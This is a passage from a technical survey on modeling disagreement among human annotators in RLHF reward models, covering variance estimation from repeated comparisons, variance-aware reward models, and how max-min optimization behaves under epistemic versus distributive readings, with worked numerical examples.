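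Linking pairs of answers to the same person makes an approximate estimate possible. This is Lemma 5.3. It uses a model $J$ that learns to predict two answers jointly. Let $J_1$ be the probability that someone picks A on both of two occasions, and $J_2$ the probability that they pick A and then B. Then $J_1 = \mathbb{E}[P^2]$ and $J_1 + J_2 = \mathbb{E}[P]$, so the variance of $P$ is $J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2$. To turn this into a variance of rewards, Shirali and colleagues approximate the logistic curve by a straight line around the average gap $\bar\Delta$ and divide by the square of its slope there:

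$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward gap}) \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

For the population with $t = 0.3$, the variance of $P$ is 0.09. At the true average reward gap of 1.41, the formula gives a gap variance of 3.6, close to the correct 3.8. But at 0.69, the gap estimated from the pooled votes, it gives 1.8. The method therefore has to estimate the average gap and the variance together. The straight-line approximation also fails for people who never change their answers, because their reward gaps have no upper limit.

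In practice, annotators don't need to see the same pair twice. The joint model can be trained on any two comparisons by the same person, and it extrapolates to the case where both comparisons are of the same pair. This makes data collection much cheaper, but the variance estimate is then only as accurate as the extrapolation.

Anonymous votes contain one clue about whether people's preferences differ when people compare three or more responses. If a single Bradley-Terry model generated the votes, the chances of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A would multiply to the same number as the chances of the three opposite results. A mixture of people with different rewards can make these products unequal. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups, one assigning the three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the other 1, 2 and 4. The products are 0.0478 and 0.0491, so detecting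 the difference would take a very large dataset. Unequal products wouldn't prove that people differ, because individuals whose own choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model could also produce them.

One person's ranking of three responses is more informative than three anonymous votes because it links three comparisons to the same individual. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues propose such ternary feedback because ordinary pairwise votes can mix different groups' signals so that they can't be separated.

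### How many repeats a ranking needs

Two votes per person are enough to measure how much choice probabilities vary, but ranking responses by average utility takes more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a trained policy falls short of the highest average utility developers could achieve if they knew everyone's utilities. They also show that one comparison per user may not be enough to identify the best response, even with arbitrarily many users.

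Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, rank language models by average utility, where utility lies between 0 and 1 and may vary freely across users and tasks. Each user compares one pair of models $d$ times on one task, and every comparison is an independent Bradley-Terry draw. The number of repeats that is necessary and sufficient for ranking the models grows as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

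To see why so few suffice, write a user's utility difference in terms of the probability $p$ that they prefer the first model. With a known reliability parameter $\beta$, the difference is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the chance that the first model wins $k$ times in a row, so it can be estimated from how often that happens, without knowing $p$. Thus $d$ repeats give unbiased estimates of the first $d$ terms. The remaining terms shrink geometrically because utilities between 0 and 1 keep $p$ away from 0 and 1. Averaging over many users removes the random error, leaving only the small error from omitting those terms.

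Aiyer and Shao choose $d$ so that their bound on this contribution is at most an eighth of the smallest gap. With $\beta = 1$, that requires 12 repeats per user and task for a gap of 0.1, 18 for a gap of 0.01 and 24 for a gap of 0.001. Making the gap ten times smaller adds about six repeats.

No method can do fundamentally better, because $d$ votes give information only about the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ across users. A sequence with $w$ wins in $d$ comparisons has probability $p^w(1-p)^{d-w}$, a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$, so its average over users depends only on those averages. Two populations that match on all of them produce the same data, as the two populations with an AA rate of 40% did after two votes. But utility depends on $\log(p/(1-p))$, which isn't a polynomial, so the two populations can rank the models in opposite orders. The largest utility gap that can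 be hidden this way shrinks exponentially with $d$, which is where the logarithm comes from.

Some obvious methods need far more repeats. One fits each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, constrains the estimate to lie between −1 and 1, and averages over users. If a user's true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high. The resulting bias is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and adding users doesn't remove it, so this method needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats.

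Aiyer and Shao also propose a method that doesn't require every user to answer so many times. It draws the number of repeats at random for each user and gives more weight to the later terms, because fewer users reach them. In their simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user as the smallest gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002, though a few users still had to answer many times.

Existing data look different. Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Its January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. Each user's votes are mostly on different prompts, so they are not repeats in the required sense.

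Adding more users doesn't make up for having few answers from each. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for a model in which each user has an ideal item, described by $d$ features, and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. All users share the same way of measuring distance, which has to be learned from their answers. If each user makes $d$ or fewer comparisons, then for almost any set of items, infinitely many users reveal nothing about the shared measure, even if they report exactly how much they prefer one item to another. This is because each new user adds at most $d$ answers but also $d$ unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal item.

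The solution is to assume more structure. If many items fall into sets that each vary along only a few features, Wang, So and Vinayak's method can learn the measure for each set from a few comparisons per user and combine the results. Methods that group annotators, such as MaxMin-RLHF, also assume structure. They assume that everyone belongs to one of a few types, so one person's answers to many different questions can replace repeated answers to the same question.

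### Reward models that predict a variance

Another approach changes the reward model instead of the annotation, so that it predicts a mean and a variance for each response. The mean-and-variance model by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, was somewhat better than an ordinary reward model at recognizing contested pairs. Comparisons alone don't determine the predicted variance, so it isn't necessarily a measure of disagreement.

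Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why. In a Gaussian reward model, the utility of response $y$ is a random draw with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the fraction unchanged. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the mean of A is 100 and both standard deviations are 100, it also wins 76% of the time. Adding a constant to every mean makes no difference either. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem of scale only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

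Fang and colleagues solve this with judgments of single responses. For each response, someone states whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two probabilities of a "yes". Each threshold gives one equation, $r - \tau_k = s\,z_k$, and solving the two together gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

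With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the response has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If the share above 0 is only 69% and the share above 1 is still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold wouldn't be enough, because a low share of judgments above it could mean a low mean or a wide spread.

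The thresholds determine the size of the spread but not its source. The total variance is the variance between people's stable values plus the variance in one person's judgments across occasions. If each person's judgments vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, 84% of judgments exceed 0 and 50% exceed 1. The percentages are the same if each person has a fixed value and those values are distributed around 1 with the same standard deviation. Separating the two parts requires more than one judgment per person.

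The experiments also depart from the theory. Preference datasets rarely include threshold judgments, so Fang and colleagues derived theirs from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. These labels improved predictions in the paper's tests, but a variance calibrated on model scores doesn't measure how much people disagree.

### Watching an ensemble as the data grow

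Developers who already have an ensemble can add data to test whether some of the disagreement among its models comes from limited data. That part should shrink as the data grow, while differences between groups of people should remain.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical basis for the first half of this test in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They prove that if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the training loss is lowest when the reward matches the annotators' own, up to an added constant. Reward models that reach this minimum must therefore agree on the difference in reward between any two responses. In a toy experiment with about 33,000 comparisons, a small network recovered a preference with two separate peaks almost exactly.

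In the earlier example, half the population picks A 80% of the time and the other half 40%. Reward models trained on random samples of the pooled votes learn a gap of 0.41, give or take sampling error. Models trained on each half separately learn gaps of 1.39 and −0.41, which are 1.79 apart.

| Votes per model | Typical difference between two models trained on pooled votes | Difference between the two halves' models |
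|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 1.79 ± 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.79 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1.79 ± 0.003 |

With a million pooled votes, the reward models agree almost completely, although the two halves of the population tend to have opposite preferences. A small spread means that the models have learned the same summary of the votes. The spread can be large because there are too few votes to determine that summary or because training failed to reach it.

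When there are many responses, Shirali and colleagues identify that summary as the Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. With unlimited pooled data, DPO ranks responses by this count, and they argue that much the same holds for RLHF. So models trained on more and more of the same kind of data will converge on one ranking, whether or not anyone agrees with it.

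The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In one of the paper's examples, two equal groups prefer opposite responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the alternatives. Raising its share to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Two reward models trained on votes from the same people could therefore disagree permanently if those people compared different responses for each model. A test of whether groups differ should have them compare the same pairs.

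Comparing reward models trained on different groups of annotators requires a control, because training isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum and large networks can vary with the random seed even when data are plentiful. A developer could split the annotators at random into two sets, train a model on each, and measure how much the two models differ. If models trained on two known groups of the same sizes differ by more than that, and the excess persists as data are added, there is a lasting difference between the groups. This method requires a record of which annotator made each judgment, and it can't detect differences between groups that nobody has thought to compare.

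Adding data does not correct errors that all members of an ensemble share, such as a bias towards long answers learned from the annotators. The spread between members falls while the error remains, so a reader of the test would wrongly conclude that the problem has been solved.

### Weak preferences and careless answers

Two models might also differ persistently because one group votes less carefully than the other. Suppose both groups have the same reward gap of 1 in favor of A, but one has a reliability $\beta$ of 2 and the other a reliability of 0.5. Their models will learn gaps of 2 and 0.5, and more data won't bring these together, even though the two groups want the same thing. The votes determine only the product of reliability and reward gap. Someone who picks A 73% of the time may be a careful person with a gap of 1 or a less careful one with a gap of 2.

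Transport economists have argued for years about whether choice data can separate noise from real differences in preference. Their models estimate how much weight travelers give to features such as time and cost. Travelers can differ in taste, so that one cares more about time relative to cost than another does. They can also differ in scale, so that one's weights are all larger by the same factor, relative to the random part of the choice. A traveler with weights of 4 on time and 2 on cost makes the same trade-offs as one with weights of 2 and 1, but chooses more consistently.

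Some researchers developed special models to find out how much of the variation is taste and how much is scale. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but call the attempts to separate the two "misguided", because the competing models are different ways of writing the same thing. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, add that a standard model already covers differences in scale if it allows a person's weights to be correlated with one another. Someone with a large scale has large weights on everything, as does someone who cares more about everything, so their choices look the same.

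If one group prefers A and another prefers B, differences in reliability can't explain the disagreement, as long as both groups' reliability is positive. The same is true when two groups make different trade-offs between, say, accuracy and brevity. But if both groups prefer A and one chooses it more often, that group may be choosing more carefully or may prefer A more strongly. Aiyer and Shao avoid this ambiguity by assuming that $\beta$ is known and equal for everyone. Without that assumption, even unlimited repeats would reveal only each user's $p$, not the average utility.

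If the shape of the random noise in someone's choices is unknown, choice frequencies alone can't always reveal which option they prefer. *Time Will Tell* (2021), by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, proves that response times can reveal it in some of these cases. The proof relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when they see a larger difference between the options. Two people might each pick A 60% of the time. If one hesitates, the options probably seem close to them, whereas if the other answers quickly each time, their impression of the options probably varies widely from one occasion to the next.

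Interpreting how long annotators take would require some care. They may spend several minutes reading two long responses and only seconds choosing between them, so the total time would mostly measure reading. Fast answers can also come from people who click without reading.

### What repetition cannot settle

The two-vote calculation assumes that a person's second answer is independent of their first, which fails when people remember what they chose. If 30% of the people in the uniform population remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, self-agreement rises from 52% to 66%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.07 between people whose preferences are identical. The problem grows with the number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao's model requires users to consider the question afresh each time, but few will do so when comparing the same two responses 18 times.

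A longer wait between votes weakens people's memory of their first answer but gives their preferences time to change. Suppose everyone wants a detailed answer on 60% of days and a brief one on 40%, depending on their mood. If they vote twice on the same day, they always agree with themselves, as in the divided population. If they vote a week apart and their moods are unrelated, they agree 52% of the time, as in the uniform one. The right interval depends on whether the developer wants to respect what someone wants today or what they want in general.

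Consistent error is harder still, since repeating the question only repeats the error. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, deal with one form of it. They model annotator $u$'s comparison of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$(\theta_i - \theta_j) + (\delta^u_i - \delta^u_j) + \gamma^u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ is a score that everyone shares, $\delta^u$ is the annotator's personal deviation from it, $\gamma^u$ is a tendency to click the item on one side of the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. An annotator who always clicks on the left would repeat every answer if the layout stayed the same. Swapping the sides exposes the habit, so the model can estimate $\gamma^u$ separately when positions are random. The method also assumes that most annotators follow the shared score, so it tends to treat disagreement as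 exceptional.

Other consistent errors end up in $\delta^u$, where they look just like personal preferences. Someone who never checks the sources in a response, or who always takes confidence for accuracy, will consistently deviate from the shared score. One task in the HodgeRank study shows that such deviations are not always a matter of taste. Annotators judged which of two photographed people was older. This question has a correct answer, yet the annotators had distinct personal rankings. The shared ranking put a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, while one annotator whose ranking differed greatly from it got that pair right. Another annotator ranked most of the faces against the majority, and Xu, Xiong and colleagues recommend removing such a person from the data.

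The researchers could compare each ranking with the real ages. When annotators choose between two chatbot responses, their votes alone don't show whether a stable disagreement reflects a mistake or a preference. Someone may be able to check a factual claim in the responses, or the annotators can explain what they were looking for.

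## What worst-case optimization guarantees under each reading

Developers can run worst-case optimization without knowing whether their reward functions disagree because of error or because people want different things, since the calculation is the same. But the guarantee means something different in each case and holds under different conditions.

### One inequality, two promises

Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the average reward that function $r_k$ assigns to a policy's responses, and let $m$ be the lowest of these averages for the trained policy $\hat\pi$. Then

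$$V_k(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; m = \min_j V_j(\hat\pi) \quad\text{for every } k.$$

On the epistemic reading, the policy earns at least $m$ if the true reward function is in the set, and it may earn well above that. On the distributive reading, $V_k$ is what group $k$ gets, so no group gets less than $m$, but one group gets exactly $m$.

The inequality holds by definition, so what it guarantees about the true reward depends on which functions are in the set. An ensemble of five reward models will almost never contain the true reward exactly, but it doesn't have to. The policy also earns at least $m$ under any weighted average of the five, and if one member is within $\delta$ of the true reward on every response, the policy earns at least $m - \delta$ under the true reward.

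Worst-case optimization doesn't help when all the reward models in an ensemble overrate the same responses, which can happen by chance. Suppose each of five models has an independent 50% chance of overrating any given response, so that all five overrate one response in 32 on average. Among 1,000 equally good responses, about 31 will then look better than they are even by their lowest score, and training will favor those 31.

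### What belongs in the set

On the epistemic reading, the set should contain every reward function that is plausible given the data. Adding a wrong function weakens the guarantee only by lowering $m$, and removing one improves it. On the distributive reading, the set needs one function for each group whose preferences should count. Leaving a group out removes its protection, and including a function that describes nobody can reduce the reward of real groups for the sake of one that doesn't exist.

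Maximizing the minimum reward ignores weights, which would mean different things under the two readings. If the reward functions are rival guesses, each weight would be the probability that a guess is right. Developers can reasonably drop a function that has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, unless the stakes are enormous. If the functions represent groups, each weight would be a group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of users certainly exists, and developers who drop it are deciding that its members don't count.

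More data should weaken the epistemic minimum but not the distributive one. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, provide a formula that shows this. They consider services such as speech recognition, where developers want to protect minorities but don't know which users belong to them. Their method minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions of users within a certain distance of the actual one, using a measure called the chi-squared divergence. They prove that the result limits the loss of every group with at least a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the users if the distance is

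$$\rho = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2.$$

To protect groups as small as 20% of users, the distance $\rho$ has to be 16, and for 10% it has to be 81. Adding users to the dataset doesn't change these values, because the formula doesn't include the number of users. Hashimoto and colleagues note that earlier work on robustness used a distance proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. That choice suits sampling error, because a large enough sample makes the worst case almost the same as the average.

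Reward models show the same contrast without anyone setting a distance. As the previous section described, the members of an ensemble converge with more data, so their minimum approaches their mean, while models of groups that want different things stay apart. However, some epistemic uncertainty may remain because more data of the same kind may provide no information about responses unlike any in the dataset, and caution about those responses should not decrease.

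### Minimum over responses or over groups

Ensemble methods and MaxMin-RLHF also take the minimum at different stages. Suppose there are three possible responses and two reward functions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second function | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The response-level minimum uses the bottom row, so its best policy always answers C, which is worth 4 under both functions. The group-level minimum averages each function over the policy's responses, then takes the lower average. Its best policy answers A and B half the time each, which averages 5 under both functions. No policy can average more than 5 under both, because the two rewards add up to 10 for A or B and 8 for C.

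For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_k r_k(y)\Big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(y)\big],$$

with equality if the policy always gives the same response. The response-level minimum is therefore the more cautious of the two. A developer who uses it for groups still gets a valid guarantee, but may settle for a policy worth 4 to each group when one worth 5 is available.

A KL penalty softens both policies, but they still differ. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often and $\tau = 1$, the response-level policy gives C 96% of the time. The group-level policy gives A and B 42% of the time each and C only 16%. In this symmetric example, maximizing the group-level minimum is the same as training on the plain average of the two functions, which scores A and B at 5 and C at 4. In general, it is the same as training on a weighted average whose weights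 depend on the rewards and need not match anyone's credences or any group's size.

The even mix is a risky hedge against error. If the first function is the true one, the policy averages 5 by giving an excellent answer half the time and a worthless one the other half. That is acceptable if good answers make up for bad ones, but C is safer if a single bad answer could do lasting damage. A developer with definite credences also doesn't need the mix, because its expected score is never higher than that of the best single response. A developer who is 60% sure of the first function expects 6 from A, 5 from the mix and 4 from C. At exactly 50%, A, B and the mix are all worth 5. If the developer later finds out which function is right, the policy can drop the mix.

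As a compromise between people, the same mix is a lottery that gives each group its favorite answer half the time, and no further information about the answers would make the lottery unnecessary. Whether it is fairer than C depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or their outcomes. Over hundreds of conversations the luck evens out and the mix looks better, but C may be preferable for someone who asks one important question. If the policy can tell which group a user belongs to, it can answer A to one group and B to the other, which is worth 10 to everyone. The epistemic reading rules this out, because with a single true reward either A or B is the wrong answer for every user.

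Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF objective averages over prompts as well as responses. If medical and legal questions are equally common, a policy could therefore also reach 5 for each group by always answering A to the medical questions and B to the legal ones. Neither group is worse off overall, but one of them never gets the medical advice it wants.

### The zero point problem

Both kinds of minimum compare one function's numbers with another's, although comparison data don't fix the zero point of either. Take two responses, A and B, and two new reward functions, with $r_1(A)=5$, $r_1(B)=3$, $r_2(A)=2$ and $r_2(B)=5$. The lower score is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the minimum favors B. Now add 4 to both of the second function's rewards, making them 6 for A and 9 for B. The second function still scores B 3 points higher and predicts the same votes. But the lower score is now 5 for A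 and 3 for B, so the minimum favors A. The average favors B both before the change (4 to 3.5) and after it (6 to 5.5).

Allowing the policy to mix responses doesn't solve the problem. Without a KL penalty, a policy that answers A with probability $q$ is worth $3 + 2q$ under the first function and $5 + c - 3q$ under the second, where $c$ is the added constant. The group-level minimum is highest where these are equal, at

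$$q = \frac{2+c}{5},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Each point added to the second function raises the share of A by 20 percentage points. At $c = -2$ or below, the policy always answers B, and at $c = 3$ or above it always answers A. On the distributive reading, an arbitrary constant decides how much say each group has, and a large enough constant takes one group out of the decision completely.

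In practice, the additive constant in a reward model's scores depends on factors such as the model's starting weights and when training stops. It can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. As published, MaxMin-RLHF doesn't put the groups' rewards on a common scale before picking the lowest, so a group could get priority merely because its reward model tends to output low numbers.

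Worst-case optimization also goes wrong when values are in different units. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) study how to share scarce health resources, such as blood sugar monitors, among groups of patients. In one example, $b$ units of the resource are worth $C(b+1)$ to one group and $\epsilon(b+1)$ to another, where $C$ is very large and $\epsilon$ very small. If $C$ is 1,000, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and there are two monitors to give out, maximizing the minimum gives both to the second group. That group's value rises from 0.001 to 0.003, while the first group forgoes a gain of 2,000. Killian and colleagues present this as a weakness of max-min when groups really differ that much, but if the two values are in different units, the result is meaningless.

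### What comparisons can settle

Shirali and colleagues generalize the zero point problem in their Proposition 3.1. Suppose a rule combines the rewards that different types of people assign to a response into one score. If that score must order responses the same way for every set of reward functions that fits the comparisons, then under mild conditions the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which rules out the minimum.

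The proof starts from the fact that each type's rewards can all shift by a constant without changing any choice. Write $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ for the lists of rewards that the types give to responses A and B, $\mathbf c$ for a list of arbitrary constants, one per type, and $f$ for the rule. The constants must not affect the comparison, so the proof makes the gap between the two scores depend only on the differences in reward, through some function $\psi$:

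$$f(\mathbf b + \mathbf c) - f(\mathbf a + \mathbf c) = \psi(\mathbf b - \mathbf a).$$

If we set $\mathbf c = -\mathbf a$ and write $\mathbf r$ for $\mathbf b - \mathbf a$, we get $f(\mathbf r) = f(\mathbf 0) + \psi(\mathbf r)$. Substituting this back gives $\psi(\mathbf r + \mathbf d) = \psi(\mathbf r) + \psi(\mathbf d)$. If $f$ is continuous or monotone, only weighted sums satisfy that equation.

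One step requires more than the proposition does. To keep the order of responses fixed, the difference on the left only has to keep its sign, not its size. For instance, the cube of the average reward isn't a weighted sum, but it always ranks responses as the average does. The stricter condition makes sense if the aim is to keep the policy fixed, because a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps. The minimum meets neither this condition nor the weaker one about order.

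The result also depends on several assumptions:

- **There are many varied responses.** The proof needs rewards that can take any value within some range. If every group prefers A to B, the minimum prefers A whatever the constants are, so the problem arises only when groups disagree. Language offers so many possible responses that this assumption seems reasonable.
- **The rule scores one response at a time.** MaxMin-RLHF compares averages over a whole policy, so the proposition doesn't strictly cover it. But the argument still works if one treats each policy as a single option, and the example in which $q$ depends on $c$ shows the same failure.
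- **Everyone's choices are equally noisy.** If groups differ in how carefully they choose, weighted sums aren't safe either. In the example above, the first function prefers A by 2 points and the second prefers B by 3. If the second group only looks more decided because its members choose twice as consistently, its gap is really 1.5 on the first group's scale, and the average favors A.
- **Developers know nothing except the comparisons.** The proposition doesn't say that it is meaningless to ask which group is worst off, only that comparisons can't answer the question.

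The proposition doesn't specify the weights, so a rule that gives all the weight to one group also satisfies it. Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting each person equally because, they argue, anything else needs a strong justification. That is a moral argument, not part of the proof. They add that the result excludes Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together. Killian and colleagues point out that changing one group's units doesn't affect how Nash welfare ranks the options, but changing a zero point does. In the example, the product is 10 for A and 15 for B. Adding 4 to the second function reverses the ranking, with 30 for A and 27 for B.

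### Choosing a zero point

Measuring every reward relative to a reference response cancels the unknown constants. Shirali and colleagues' result doesn't rule out this approach, since they note that their proposition doesn't cover rules that use other responses to score one. However, different reference points give different answers. The table applies several to the same example, again without a KL penalty.

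| Zero point | First function (A, B) | Second function (A, B) | Higher minimum | Share of A in the best mix | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5, 3 | 2, 5 | B | 40% | B |
| 4 added to the second function | 5, 3 | 6, 9 | A | 100% | B |
| Response A is zero | 0, −2 | 0, 3 | A | 100% | B |
| Response B is zero | 2, 0 | −3, 0 | B | 0% | B |
| Each function's best response is zero | 0, −2 | −3, 0 | B | 40% | B |
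| Worst response is zero, best is one | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie | 50% | Tie |

Normalizing every reward function so that the reference response scores zero turns max-min into a search for changes that raise the score under every function. Any change that lowers the score under even one function has a negative minimum, so the reference beats it. If the functions disagree about whether A or B is better, max-min therefore prefers whichever of the two is the reference.

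That can be what a developer wants on the epistemic reading. Under the ordinary guarantee, training can still make the policy worse. In the three-response example, suppose the reference model always answers A and the first function is the true reward. The reference model earns 10, and training it to maximize the group-level minimum lowers that to 5. If developers first subtract the reference model's average reward from each function, the reference model scores zero under every function. The trained policy then scores at least zero under each, so it is no worse than the reference model if the true reward is in the set.

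For groups, the same calculation guarantees that no group is worse off than under the reference model. This guarantee is less attractive if the reference model already favored one group. In the three-response example, a reference model that always answers A gives the first group 10 and the second group 0, and any move towards B or C would lower the first group's reward. Maximizing the normalized minimum therefore leaves the policy unchanged and preserves the first group's advantage, even though the rule is meant to help the worst-off group.

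Measuring from each function's best response gives the worst-case regret, the furthest the policy falls short of what it could have achieved for any one function alone. Shirali and colleagues mention a method by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that minimizes a form of worst-case regret across groups. Regret doesn't favor the status quo, but it depends on which responses count as available. Rescaling every function to run from zero to one also removes differences in units, but it treats a group that barely cares as if it had as much at stake as one that cares a great deal.

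Another reply is to collect information other than comparisons. Annotators could say whether each response is acceptable, as in the threshold judgments of Fang and colleagues described earlier, and developers could set zero at the boundary of acceptability. On the epistemic reading, this zero must be calibrated, and developers can check the calibration against known outcomes. On the distributive reading, "acceptable" must also mean the same thing to different groups. Otherwise, a strict group that calls few responses acceptable would look badly off and gain priority, even if its members don't mind the responses any more than others do.

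### Decisions under ignorance

The two readings come from different traditions. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the epistemic reading in the 1940s. He proposed judging each decision rule by its largest expected loss over all the states of the world that might be true, and choosing the rule with the smallest. He borrowed the mathematics from John von Neumann's theory of two-player games, with nature as the opponent, and thought the approach reasonable when no prior probabilities are available. Mixing also comes from game theory, since a player who randomizes is harder to exploit.

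Training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward models overrate. This weakens a standard objection to worst-case optimization, which is that no opponent chooses the outcome, so there is no reason to expect the worst. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends the response-level minimum only where one expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction.

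Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a less extreme theory in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They were responding to Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. They replaced one of the usual axioms of expected utility with a weaker one and added another, which holds that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. They proved that a person who satisfies the axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Applied to reward functions, this gives

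$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_k p_k V_k(\pi),$$

where $p_k$ is the credence that $r_k$ is the true reward and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of credences the developer is willing to consider. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only one distribution, the formula gives ordinary expected reward. If it contains all of them, it gives Wald's rule.

In the three-response example, suppose a developer puts the chance that the first function is right between 30% and 70%. The lowest expected reward is 3 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 5 for the even mix, so the mix is best. If further evidence narrows the range to between 55% and 80%, the lowest expected reward for A rises to 5.5 and the developer can stop hedging. In this theory, narrowing the range makes the worst case matter less even though the developer's attitude to risk stays the same.

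Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also has the zero point problem. Its decision-maker has many probability distributions but only one utility function. To apply the theory here, one has to treat "the first function is right" and "the second function is right" as two states of the world and assume that a reward of 5 is equally good in both, which comparisons don't establish.

The distributive reading comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice, discussed earlier with Rawls and Harsanyi. The formula above covers it too, if $p_k$ is the weight on group $k$. It gives the average if the set contains only the population shares, and the egalitarian rule if the set contains every possible weighting. Sets in between give some priority to the worst-off. A developer can't determine how large the set should be from evidence about preferences, because its size expresses how much priority the worst-off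 deserve. Rawls's thought experiment links the two traditions by treating a question of fairness as a choice under ignorance.

### When robustness and fairness coincide

Machine-learning research often treats the two readings as equivalent. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that minimizing the worst group's loss is a standard objective in robust learning, and that fairness researchers use the same objective when the groups are demographic. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, equate worst-group accuracy with Rawlsian max-min fairness. Killian and colleagues call their max-min objective both robust and egalitarian. Hashimoto and colleagues describe their method as a "direct instantiation" of Rawls's theory, with accuracy as the resource society distributes.

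The equation holds only if the groups consist of people who bear the losses, the losses are comparable between groups, and a lower loss means that a group is better off. The first condition can fail in robust learning, where a group may be a set of photographs of water birds taken on land. Raising accuracy on those photographs isn't fair or unfair to anyone.

Speech recognition comes close to meeting these conditions. Speakers with different accents all want an accurate transcript, and one wrong word is roughly as bad for one speaker as for another. Because there is a correct transcript, worst-case optimization both guards against a model that is unreliable for some speakers and treats those speakers fairly. A better model could also improve accuracy for everyone. Preference data meet the conditions much less well. Groups may want opposite responses, which no improvement in accuracy can reconcile,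 and the zero points of their rewards are arbitrary.

Even with a measurable loss, it can be hard to tell who is worst off. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on a text autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They used feedback from 1,000 crowdworkers to simulate how many users of each kind would stay. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered the majority's. But the minority group then turned out to be more satisfied than the majority despite its higher loss, apparently because users valued completions of slang more than completions of common words.

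Protecting the worst-off group is also different from making groups equal. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that improving worst-case performance doesn't necessarily reduce the gaps between groups, although it does in some experiments. Max-min optimization selects a policy worth 5 to one group and 20 to another over a policy worth 4 to both.

When developers don't know the groups, the two aims can conflict directly. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues ignores examples with a loss below a threshold and gives the most weight to those with the highest losses, on the assumption that a neglected minority produced them. They acknowledge that this runs counter to classical robust statistics, which discards outliers, and that an adversary could create high-loss examples that look like a minority group's. Noisy data pose a similar problem. If most similar votes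 contradict a vote, the noise filter of Pan and colleagues would tend to remove it, while the method of Hashimoto and colleagues would tend to increase its weight.

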